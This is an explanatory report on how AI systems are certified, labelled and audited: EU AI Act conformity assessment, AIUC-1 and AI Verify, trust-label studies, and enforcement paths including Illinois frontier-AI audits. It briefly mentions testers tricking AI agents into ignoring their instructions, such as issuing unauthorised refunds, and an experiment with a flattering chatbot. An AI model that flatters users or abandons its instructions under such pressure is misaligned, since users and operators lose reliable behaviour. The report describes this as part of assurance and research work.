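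### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a provider must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but engineers could disagree about what that means for a face recognition system. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details.

The European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard. After they publish it, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law, but it has to produce the evidence.

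EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first AI Act standard to get this far. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives July 12, 2026 as its adoption date and October 14 as the date it takes legal effect, after citation in the Official Journal. The standards organisations wrote that "this standard changes everything" in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

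EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so the presumption of conformity extends to the Act's article on quality management but not to its requirements for the AI system itself. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record-keeping are to follow. Until the standards for the system requirements are in place, a company that makes face recognition systems cannot choose self-assessment just because it follows EN 18286. It would have to use a notified body, unless the Commission issued its own specifications instead.

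A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is no substitute for following EN 18286. The ISO standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI, while the Act requires the European one to protect people's health, safety and rights. A company with the ISO certificate will already have done part of the work of following EN 18286, but an authority need not presume from it that the company complies with the Act.

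The European standards are late. To speed them up, an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a draft skip the final formal vote if it gets a positive response in its public enquiry. The experts then deal with the comments only in the next version, so a known weakness can remain in a standard while companies already get legal credit for following it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has also questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the standard-writing process is. Openness and inclusiveness matter more here than in a standard for screw sizes, because the experts are in effect deciding how much error or bias is legally acceptable.

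### Which dates apply now

The high-risk rules were to apply from August 2, 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to the dates in the table, officially because of delays in writing standards and setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, therefore shows the Act taking full effect in 2028.

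Systems already on the market get more time, possibly without limit. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply, it may keep selling the same type and model without any assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it, unassessed, in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The exemption discourages providers from making significant changes to an old design, even to fix a fault.

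Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

It is doubtful that there will be enough notified bodies. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that the association of notified bodies for medical devices warned in October 2025 that a shortage could "massively hinder" the Act. Its members had been through a similar bottleneck when the EU tightened its medical device rules. DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced in March that it was the first certifier accredited for biometric AI systems under the Act. Accreditation shows that DEKRA is competent, but a certifier becomes a notified body only when its government notifies it. The Commission must publish a current list of notified bodies (European Commission, *Article 35*),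 and a provider should check it before signing a contract.

### The declaration and the CE mark

After the system passes the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and keeps the declaration for ten years. The provider also puts the CE mark on the system, or displays it digitally, and for most of the listed uses registers the system in an EU database, as *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explains.

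The mark is the same whether a notified body spent six months assessing the system or the provider assessed it alone. The only visible difference is that a notified body's identification number appears beside the mark if one was involved, and many buyers will not know to look for it.

Companies can also buy voluntary certificates that refer to the AI Act. TÜV SÜD, another German testing company, offers one to manufacturers that want an early opinion on their products. It states clearly in its announcement on PresseBox that the certificate does not replace the declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE mark. A customer who sees only the certificate on a website may not learn this.

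### Two schemes outside the AI Act

#### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up that also offers insurance against agent failures, launched it in 2025. Its six groups of criteria cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and effects on society.

An accredited auditor checks the company's policies and safeguards, and testers try to trick the agent into ignoring its instructions, producing harmful content, inventing facts or misusing its tools. For a customer service agent, a tester might pose as a customer and try to talk it into issuing an unauthorised refund. The certificate lasts a year, and the testers return every three months.

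Desai reports that in 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, began to offer AIUC-1 together with its own SOC 2 examination. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' data. It is not a certificate, although companies often advertise it as one. Desai thinks an assessment needs two kinds of expertise, and the combination supplies both. An accountant can establish that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions, and a tester can establish whether a stranger can get the agent to break those instructions in conversation.

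A certifier that sells insurance and bears part of the cost when a certified agent fails has a reason to test the agent properly, which an ordinary certifier lacks. But a demanding test may also put off insurance customers. It should become clearer which effect is stronger once there are enough claims to compare certified agents with others.

#### AI Verify, a toolkit

AI Verify is a toolkit, and a company that uses it does not receive a certificate. Singapore's government introduced it in 2022 and released it as free, open-source software a year later. It covers eleven principles, including transparency, fairness, robustness and human oversight.

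A bank could use the software on a model that decides who gets a loan. The bank installs the software on its own computers and supplies the model and some test data. To measure fairness, the software compares the model's error rates for different groups, using a measure that the bank chooses. To measure explainability, it estimates how much each piece of information, such as income, affects the decisions. To measure robustness, it alters the inputs slightly and records how often the model changes its answer. The bank also works through a checklist on all eleven principles and points to documents as evidence. The software then combines the test results and the completed checklist in a report.

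AI Verify sets no pass mark, and its makers state that it cannot guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. The bank picks the data, the measure of fairness and the readers of the report, which makes this a first-party audit. Such an audit is quite useful, since an engineer can find a fault and fix it the next day without negotiating a contract. An outside auditor can also run the software. The results become misleading only if the bank advertises that its model "passed" AI Verify.

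The original tools were for conventional models that sort or predict from tables and images. Singapore later added a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for testing large language models.

### When a certified system changes

A provider may retrain an AI system the week after certification, whereas a kettle leaves the factory in the form that the certifier examined. After training on another 50,000 applications, for example, hiring software might rank people differently under the same name and certificate.

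An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid when the company releases a new version of its model, because the certificate does not cover the model's behaviour. At their next visit, the auditors can check whether the company tested the new version as its own rules require.

Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters what the system is for. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider described in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

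This is a sensible compromise, since the alternative would be a new assessment every month, but how well it works depends largely on how the provider writes the description. Suppose the hiring software is right 90% of the time when the provider assesses it, and the plan allows monthly retraining as long as accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After a year, accuracy could be down to 78% without any step having broken the plan. If the plan instead compared each version with the one originally assessed, accuracy could fall no lower than 89%. A competent notified body would notice this difference, but providers assess hiring software themselves, without a notified body.

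Who decides whether a change is substantial also depends on who assessed the system. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. A provider that did its own assessment makes this decision itself, at least until an authority investigates.

When a vendor builds its system on another company's language model, that company may replace the model without warning. The Digital Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The vendor would be wise to include advance notice of new versions in that agreement.

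AIUC-1 handles change by testing quarterly. This is a clear improvement on annual testing, but if a company released a new model every three weeks, the testers would still see only about four of the year's 17 versions. A certifier could cover the rest by requiring the company to run an agreed set of tests before each update and send in the results, though the certifier would then rely partly on the company's honesty.

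### When the applicant pays the certifier

Companies nearly always pay for their own certification, which creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment measured. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

Accreditation is the main safeguard. An EU certifier generally has to use the accreditation body in its own country, so it cannot look for a lenient one in the way its clients can look for a lenient certifier. Notified bodies must also tell each other which quality management systems they have refused to approve, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another until it gets approval. However, an accreditation body mostly examines how a certifier works and sees only a sample of its files and visits, so it may never see a product that goes wrong.

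#### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. From 1997, its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had chosen and paid. TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality management and its design documents, which specified an approved medical silicone, but PIP was filling most of its implants with a much cheaper industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, several hundred thousand women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison for fraud.

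TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, and Mas admitted that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. In that time, it never tested an implant or looked at PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of the certifier. In February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine a manufacturer's business records. But it had to stay alert, and if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do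 its job. The Court added that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages from one.

Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice a few months later, because nobody had shown that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence and ignored it. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle owe damages to patients if it culpably neglects its duties. French courts disagreed for years. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

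A certifier's duty is to carry out the prescribed procedure with proper care. It does not guarantee the product, and it need not look for fraud until something points to it. The drawback of this last rule is that a certifier that examines less will see fewer warning signs.

#### What a dishonest AI provider could do

PIP's deception would be easier with software because nothing physical would have to be moved. A provider could give the notified body one model and its customers another, then swap them back before the next audit. A careless engineer could also create the same mismatch by putting the wrong version into service.

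After the scandal, the EU changed the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples from current production. These rules also cover AI in those devices. The AI Act's own procedure, which applies to biometric systems, is milder. The notified body must carry out periodic audits and may run further tests during them, but it doesn't have to make unannounced visits.

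An AI certifier could do the equivalent of taking an implant off the production line by testing the service that customers use, from an ordinary account that the provider cannot recognise as the certifier's, and comparing its answers with those of the certified version. This would cost far less than a factory visit. It wouldn't catch every substitution, because two versions can give the same answers to 1,000 test questions and differ on the next one. But a certifier that found a clear difference would have the kind of evidence that requires it to act under the *Schmitt* judgment.

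## Labels that tell the public an AI system was checked

Job applicants who want to know whether an employer's hiring software is fair are unlikely to look up its certificate, find out who accredited the certifier and read the standard. A label gives them the result of a check at a glance, as a mark or short rating. But people use the term "AI label" for four things, and only two of them include a verdict on the system.

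### Four kinds of label

| Kind | What it looks like | What the public learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | A logo that a product either has or lacks | The product met a minimum standard |
| Graded rating | A letter or a traffic light | How well the product did |
| Fact sheet | A page or box of figures and descriptions | What the system is for and how it scored, without a verdict |
| Content notice | An icon or a line of text on a picture, video or article | AI made or altered the content |

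The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for digital services, is a seal. The CE mark also looks like a seal, but providers can often apply it without an outside check. Model cards are fact sheets. They suit experts better than the public, because few people can tell from a list of error rates whether to use a product.

Pfeuffer (2026) points out in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* that when a product has no seal, customers can't tell whether it failed the check or its maker never applied. A grade leaves less doubt, because a poor product gets a visible low mark.

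### Notices that AI made the content

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Companies that offer AI tools that generate text, pictures, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. Organisations that publish a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of real people, places or events, must disclose that AI made it. They must also disclose when AI wrote text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

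Labelling duties under the Act began in August 2026, as Koltermann (2026) notes in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*. The EU also offers three free icons, described in the blog post *a label does not change behavior*. One means AI was involved in some way, another that AI made everything, and the third that AI altered something a person made.

China issued rules for labeling AI-generated content in March 2025, effective that September. They require a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden notice and flag content that appears to be AI-generated, even if the uploader didn't declare it.

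None of these notices describes the quality of the AI system. An accurate medical drawing and an invented photograph of a riot could carry the same icon, yet people still draw conclusions from it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews experiments in which labels about a post's origin reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels that warned of possible harm discouraged sharing more effectively. The review concludes that origin labels can influence people's judgement more than they should, because they establish so little about accuracy.

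### How a label is built

The maker of a label first has to choose its criteria. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, chose them for the Digital Trust Label. Academics began the list from a study of what users understood by digital trust, and a panel of independent experts developed it further. It has 35 criteria, of which 12 concern security, 8 data protection, 9 reliability and 6 "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users.

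Outside auditors then check the product against each criterion. Some criteria are much easier to check than others. An auditor can tell fairly quickly whether a service encrypts data in transit, but needs far more evidence to show that it treats all its users equally.

The maker of a graded label has to combine the results for different criteria, and the method can determine the grade. Suppose a product scores 90 out of 100 on six criteria and 20 on a seventh, fairness. Its average is 80, which earns a green light if the threshold is 75, but it gets a red light if the lowest score decides the colour. The Swiss label largely avoids this problem, because applicants have to fix any failings the auditors identify before they get the label.

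The thresholds are also a matter of judgement, and anyone who issues a real label will have to set them. Pfeuffer left them undefined in her experiments on traffic-light labels because she thinks objective criteria for grading an AI product's trustworthiness don't yet exist.

The display has to be simple, so some meaning gets lost. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the Swiss label. Eleven understood "security" roughly as the label's makers did, but only two understood "fair user interaction" correctly. Some also noticed that the label didn't cover how often an AI system gives the right answer, and worried that people would trust it blindly.

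Finally, a label needs an expiry date. The Swiss label lasts three years and requires two further audits during that time. If a company updated its model every three weeks, a single label would cover about 50 versions.

### A worked example: one A and one C

Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, tested labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. They showed people labels for two image-recognition models. MobileNetV3Small was rated A and EfficientNetB4 was rated C.

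| | MobileNetV3Small (A) | EfficientNetB4 (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per picture | 0.61 watt-seconds | 1.64 watt-seconds |
| Running time | 1.29 seconds | 2.35 seconds |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Robustness to altered pictures | 59.3% | 68.4% |

The model with the A makes about twice as many mistakes as the one with the C. It gets the better grade because it is faster and uses 37% as much energy. The A model may be the right choice for sorting holiday photographs on a phone, but a doctor looking for skin cancer would presumably prefer the C model. For this reason, Fischer and colleagues' software lets users change how much each measure counts toward the grade.

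The grades are also relative, because the software scales each model's results against those of other models. A simplified formula, which is not the researchers' own, illustrates this. A model's energy score is the lowest energy consumption in the group divided by the model's consumption, and its accuracy score is its accuracy divided by the highest in the group. The average of the two scores determines the grade, with an A from 0.85, a B from 0.70 and a C from 0.55.

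If the group contains only these two models, MobileNetV3Small scores 1 for energy and 0.78 for accuracy, which averages 0.89. The grades change when other models, invented here, join the group or replace one of its members:

| Comparison group | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| The two models alone | 0.89 (A) | 0.69 (C) |
| Both, plus a model that uses 0.25 watt-seconds and is 60% accurate | 0.59 (C) | 0.58 (C) |
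| EfficientNetB4 and a model that uses 4 watt-seconds and is 84% accurate | not in the group | 0.98 (A) |

A model's grade can change even if the model doesn't, because the grade depends on which other models it is compared with. MobileNetV3Small falls from A to C when a more efficient model joins the comparison group, and EfficientNetB4 rises from C to A when it is compared with less efficient models. A company that can influence the comparison group can therefore improve its grade without improving its product.

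Fixed thresholds solve this problem but go out of date. So many household appliances reached the top of the EU's energy scale that the EU added the grades A+, A++ and A+++. In 2021 it began returning to a stricter A to G scale. Fischer and colleagues' labels show the month of issue, the test data and the hardware, so a careful reader can at least see how old the comparison is.

### What users made of the labels

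Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom had built or trained AI models themselves. Many thought the labels would help them compare models and explain their choice to customers. But one took "robustness" to mean that a model rarely invents facts, a problem picture classifiers don't have. Another asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?"

Seeing energy use on a label also prompted interviewees to discuss it, though they had hardly mentioned it when describing what they needed from AI. Whoever decides what goes on a label therefore has some influence over what buyers care about. The interviews collected opinions, so they don't establish whether the labels led to better choices.

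#### Seals

Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample representative of the population by age and gender. Each person chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as hiring. They rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100, then learned about the Digital Trust Label and rated the same systems again, this time with the label.

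| | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

The label helped more where the stakes were higher, but people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. The study had no control group, and participants who rate the same system twice can easily guess that the researchers expect a higher second score.

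De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, largely avoided this problem by randomly choosing who saw a label. Their three experiments had 128, 232 and 846 participants. In the first two, people imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional system that decides who gets an interview. The label raised their trust and their intention to use such systems.

In the second experiment, a label that listed the EU expert group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did. This is a little worrying, because the same list could appear on every certified system, so participants learned what the label stood for but nothing more about MyJob.

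The third experiment used a broadly representative British sample and included low-stakes systems. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to use the system was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it. This 0.64-point gap was smaller than in the first two experiments, where the label added 1.1 points and more than 2 points. Those experiments recruited volunteers through social media and personal messages, which probably explains part of the difference. Unlike Scharowski and colleagues, de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were high.

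The researchers also found that a label on one product can harm another. People who had just seen a labelled system were less willing to use a second, unlabelled one (3.03 against 3.32) and had less confidence in its competence (3.92 against 4.21). That would be unfair to a small company with a good product and no money for an audit. The effect may be weaker in real shops, because the researchers explicitly said that the second system had not received a label, and few sellers would do the same.

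#### Grades

Pfeuffer showed 100 people from Germany and Austria invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a label that rated their trustworthiness with a red, yellow or green light, and others had no label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use rose from red to green, and people said they would pay more for a better grade. The label didn't affect their opinion of the brand, though they saw each brand with its product only once before rating it.

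People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow light. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier study of 102 people, which tested labels for data security alone. In that study, labels in words produced more trust than coloured lights, but people were willing to pay more for a good grade when the label used lights.

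If buyers assume that a product without a traffic-light label would be rated yellow, a company that expects a red rating has reason to leave the label off. Most labels in a voluntary scheme would then be green or yellow, and buyers would mistake the worst products for average ones. For this reason, Pfeuffer seems right to conclude that graded labels should be compulsory.

#### Studies that found little or no effect

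However, a preregistered online study by Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally didn't affect trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Fischer and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which seals didn't increase trust in online shops, and a later one in which they could work well, depending on the customers' country and culture.

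One possible explanation is that a label only helps a system that people distrust to begin with. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites 2020 research that found a "trust tipping point" above which labels added nothing. That fits the larger gains Scharowski and colleagues found for high-stakes systems, but not de Almeida and colleagues' finding that the stakes made no difference. The issuer's reputation may explain more. De Almeida and colleagues described their label's issuer as a specialised foundation with a panel of experts, which sounds more reassuring than an unfamiliar logo.

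### Trust is not the same as good judgement

These studies measured how much people trusted a system or how willing they were to use it, so a label that increased trust in a bad product would have counted as a success. They could not measure whether people judged the system accurately, because nearly all the systems were imaginary.

In an experiment that came closer to testing judgement, 644 people used a reliable or unreliable AI system to identify bacterial infestations, and some of them learned that it was certified. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a vendor's summary of the study, people initially trusted the certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used the system, its reliability mattered far more than the certificate. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified,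 and this lowered their trust in it.

The certificate led people to follow the system's correct advice more often, especially if the system was unreliable overall. That is a benefit, but the same thing would happen if the certificate made people more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong. The improvement in judgement would be clearer if people also rejected more of the wrong advice.

People can learn from experience not to trust a faulty AI system only if they notice its errors. Someone who follows bad directions soon finds out, but a rejected job applicant rarely learns whether the screening software made a mistake. Labels are therefore most useful, and misleading labels most harmful, where people can't easily notice errors themselves.

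A label may also change people's opinion of a system without changing what they do. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. A notice that they were talking to an AI did not significantly change how they saw it. An explicit warning about flattery made the chatbot seem less objective, but had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. If the same applies to grades, a red light could lower people's opinion of a product while many still rely on it.

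### The case against trust labels

The main objection to trust labels is that they do harm if they raise trust regardless of quality. Such labels are a form of audit washing, and the public would be better off keeping its original doubts.

A seal from a lax certifier can be almost worthless. Suppose that 80 out of 100 hiring systems are sound and 20 are faulty, and that all their makers apply for a seal. If the certifier passes 90% of the sound systems and 80% of the faulty ones, 88 systems get the seal. Of those, 72 are sound, or about 82%, compared with 80% of all the systems.

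The seal is even less reliable if the makers of faulty systems are keener to have it, a problem economists call adverse selection. If all the makers of faulty systems apply but only half the makers of sound ones do, the certifier passes 36 sound systems and 16 faulty ones. Only 69% of the systems with a seal are then sound, and a customer would do better to choose at random from all systems.

#### The TRUSTe seal

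Websites with the best-known privacy seal seem to have been less trustworthy, on average, than those without it. TRUSTe, an American company, sold the seal, which mainly certified that a website had a privacy policy and kept to it. In a study first presented in 2006, Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard, compared sites with and without the seal, using safety ratings from a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. By those ratings, about 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

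Edelman's study shows that visitors who took the seal as a sign of general safety were mistaken, though it doesn't show that the seal made any website worse. He blamed lax checks, which made the seal easy to get for the sites that had most to gain from looking respectable.

The US Federal Trade Commission took action against TRUSTe in 2014. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but according to the Commission, TRUSTe had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. It had also let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks.

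#### Would a better label avoid this?

Supporters of AI labels can reply that a graded, audited and revocable label would be much harder to abuse, and there is some evidence for this. In Edelman's study, sites with BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Grades also let a certifier report poor results, which a seal can't do, and participants in Pfeuffer's study trusted products with a red light less than products with no label.

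But TRUSTe could revoke its seal too, and it had promised yearly checks. Nobody made sure that it carried them out. Several of Scharowski and colleagues' interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess, and nearly half of Fischer and colleagues' interviewees worried that an issuer might not be objective. Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust depends on the issuer, which suggests that the public already makes some allowance for this, but most people have no way of knowing whether an issuer does its job.

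People who rely on a label also need to find out when it has been revoked. A company can leave a logo on its website after losing the right to use it, and customers won't notice. Fischer and colleagues' labels include a code that people can scan for more information. If such a code linked to the issuer's own register, people could check whether the label was still valid and which version of the system the auditors had examined.

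An issuer could publish how many applicants it rejects and how many labels it withdraws, since a label that every applicant gets is probably too easy to earn. Outsiders could also repeat Edelman's comparison for AI by testing labelled and unlabelled hiring systems on the same applications and counting the faults in each group. If the labelled systems were no better, people would be wrong to trust them more.

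## How an audit finding leads to a penalty or a fix

An audit report has no legal force of its own, so its effect depends on an enforcement path, the steps that lead from a missing audit or a bad finding to a penalty, ban, lawsuit or fix.

### Seven enforcement paths

| Path | Who starts it | What they have to prove | What the audit contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's fine or order | A regulator, on its own initiative or after a complaint | The company broke a specific rule | A lead, and often the first evidence |
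| Loss of market access | A certifier, or a market surveillance authority (a public body that polices products on sale) | The product doesn't meet the requirements | Grounds for withdrawing a certificate or product |
| Attorney general's suit | A state's chief legal officer | A violation of the law, to a court's satisfaction | Evidence of what the company did and when it knew |
| Private lawsuit | A person or business that suffered harm | Usually harm, its cause and a breach of a legal duty | Figures that one person could not collect alone |
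| Action against false claims | A consumer protection agency, an attorney general or sometimes a competitor | The company's claim was misleading | A contrast between the advertisement and the finding |
| Lost contract or insurance | A customer or an insurer | Whatever the contract specifies | A condition of the sale or the cover |
| Public pressure | Journalists, researchers or staff | Nothing formally, though a mistake costs them credibility | A fact that other people can quote |

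Audit statistics can be strong evidence in one kind of lawsuit and weak in another. Suppose an audit shows that hiring software selects women at 60% of the rate for men. In a US discrimination suit, the employer may then have to justify its selection method. An average error rate is much less useful to a patient who sues over a wrong diagnosis, because it doesn't show what went wrong in that patient's case.

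An audit can also prove that a company knew about a problem. Elisabeth Schmitt lost her case over the PIP breast implants because nobody had shown that the certifier ignored a warning sign. If an auditor warns a company's board in writing, a claimant can prove when the company learned of the fault. Some companies therefore commission sensitive audits through their lawyers, hoping to keep the results confidential.

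Regulators can act against false claims without proving that the AI system hurt anyone. The US Federal Trade Commission acted against TRUSTe because the company had promised yearly checks and skipped many of them. The White House accord is voluntary, but a developer that promised under it to hire an outside auditor and then broke that promise could face a similar case.

Contracts can work faster than any of the legal routes, because a hospital can stop using a product without waiting for a court. But the hospital must have negotiated that right in advance and have another supplier.

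### Duties to audit, to publish and to correct

A law can require a company to be audited, to publish the result or to correct any faults the auditor finds, and it may impose one of these duties without the others. A company that only has to be audited can keep the report private. If it also has to publish the result, customers and journalists can react, but the company may still leave the faults uncorrected.

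Illinois requires developers of frontier AI to have audits and publish them, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. However, developers must comply with their own published safety rules, so if an audit finds that a developer broke those rules, the developer usually has to end the violation.

The EU AI Act does nearly the opposite for hiring software. The provider can assess its own system and need not publish an audit report. But from December 2027, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's requirements must correct it, disable it or take it off the market. This duty is more useful to job applicants than a published report, but only if the provider looks for faults.

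### Complaints and inspections

In a complaint-led system, the authority waits until someone reports a problem. This costs little and directs officials to cases that people care about. New York City has relied mainly on complaints to enforce its hiring law. But people must know enough to complain. A rejected applicant may not know that the employer used software in the decision, let alone whether the employer had it audited.

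In a proactive system, the authority chooses companies and checks them without waiting for a complaint. In an early example, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, has completed its first inspections for AI practices that the EU bans, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Inspections can uncover harm that the victims never notice, but they require staff who know where to look.

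The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, uses both methods. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint tool for the public, a secure channel for whistleblowers and a third channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The third channel could be valuable because these companies see the model fail in daily use and have the technical knowledge to describe the failure. But they depend on the developer for their business, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. The Commission promises to keep their reports confidential.

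Illinois relies largely on self-reporting. Under the statute, officials must review incident reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public. The statute creates no inspection programme, but the annual audit partly substitutes for one, since the auditor looks for violations whether or not anyone has complained.

### The price of a violation

Economists often use a simple model of deterrence, in which the expected cost of a violation is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than that expected cost.

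Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion has promised to run a safety test before each release. The test would delay its next model by a month and cost $20 million in lost profit. The developer thinks that if it skips the test, there is a 30% chance that an authority will find out and impose the maximum penalty. Illinois caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, while the EU's cap for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover for a company this large.

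| Penalty | Maximum | Expected cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Illinois, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 |
| EU, general-purpose model | $300 million | $90 million |

A single Illinois penalty would be smaller than this developer's $20 million gain, even if the state caught every violation. The expected EU fine would exceed that gain if the chance of detection was above about 7%.

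These are maximum penalties, and authorities may impose much less. But one investigation may uncover several violations, and the formula leaves out legal fees, lost customers and embarrassment. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits, although an engineer who skips a test may never have heard of the penalty.

#### Why a bad audit can cost more than no audit

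A company that publishes a bad audit gives evidence to its critics, while a company that publishes nothing may risk only a small fine. Suppose a city requires vendors of hiring software to publish a yearly fairness audit, with a fine of $50,000 for failing to do so. One vendor privately learns that its software selects far fewer women than men. It estimates its costs as follows:

| | Publish the audit | Publish nothing |
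|---|---|---|
| Fine for not publishing | none | 10% chance of $50,000, or $5,000 |
| Discrimination suit costing $2 million | 15% chance, or $300,000 | 1% chance, or $20,000 |
| Lost customers | $200,000 | none |
| Expected cost | $500,000 | $25,000 |

Publishing costs this vendor 20 times as much as not publishing. To make the two costs equal, the city would have to raise the fine to $4.8 million, or catch every vendor that failed to publish and fine each of them $480,000.

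As in a voluntary labelling scheme, the published results would then come mostly from companies that did well.

Higher fines are one remedy, but a public list of the companies that must publish audit reports would probably help more, because anyone could then see which reports were missing. The law could also reduce the penalty for a company that publishes a bad result, repairs the system and passes a second audit. Injured people would still have to be free to sue. Otherwise, a company could escape liability for past harm by publishing a report about it.

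### The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act

Illinois was the first US state to require third-party audits of frontier developers. California and New York already had similar laws about disclosure, and Cooley describes independent verification as the new element in the Illinois law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House unanimously and the Senate with only five votes against, according to the Daily Herald.

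#### Who is covered

The audit duty falls on "large frontier developers". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, such a company must meet two conditions:

- It has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
- It and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

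The computing threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train a dangerous model could stay below it.

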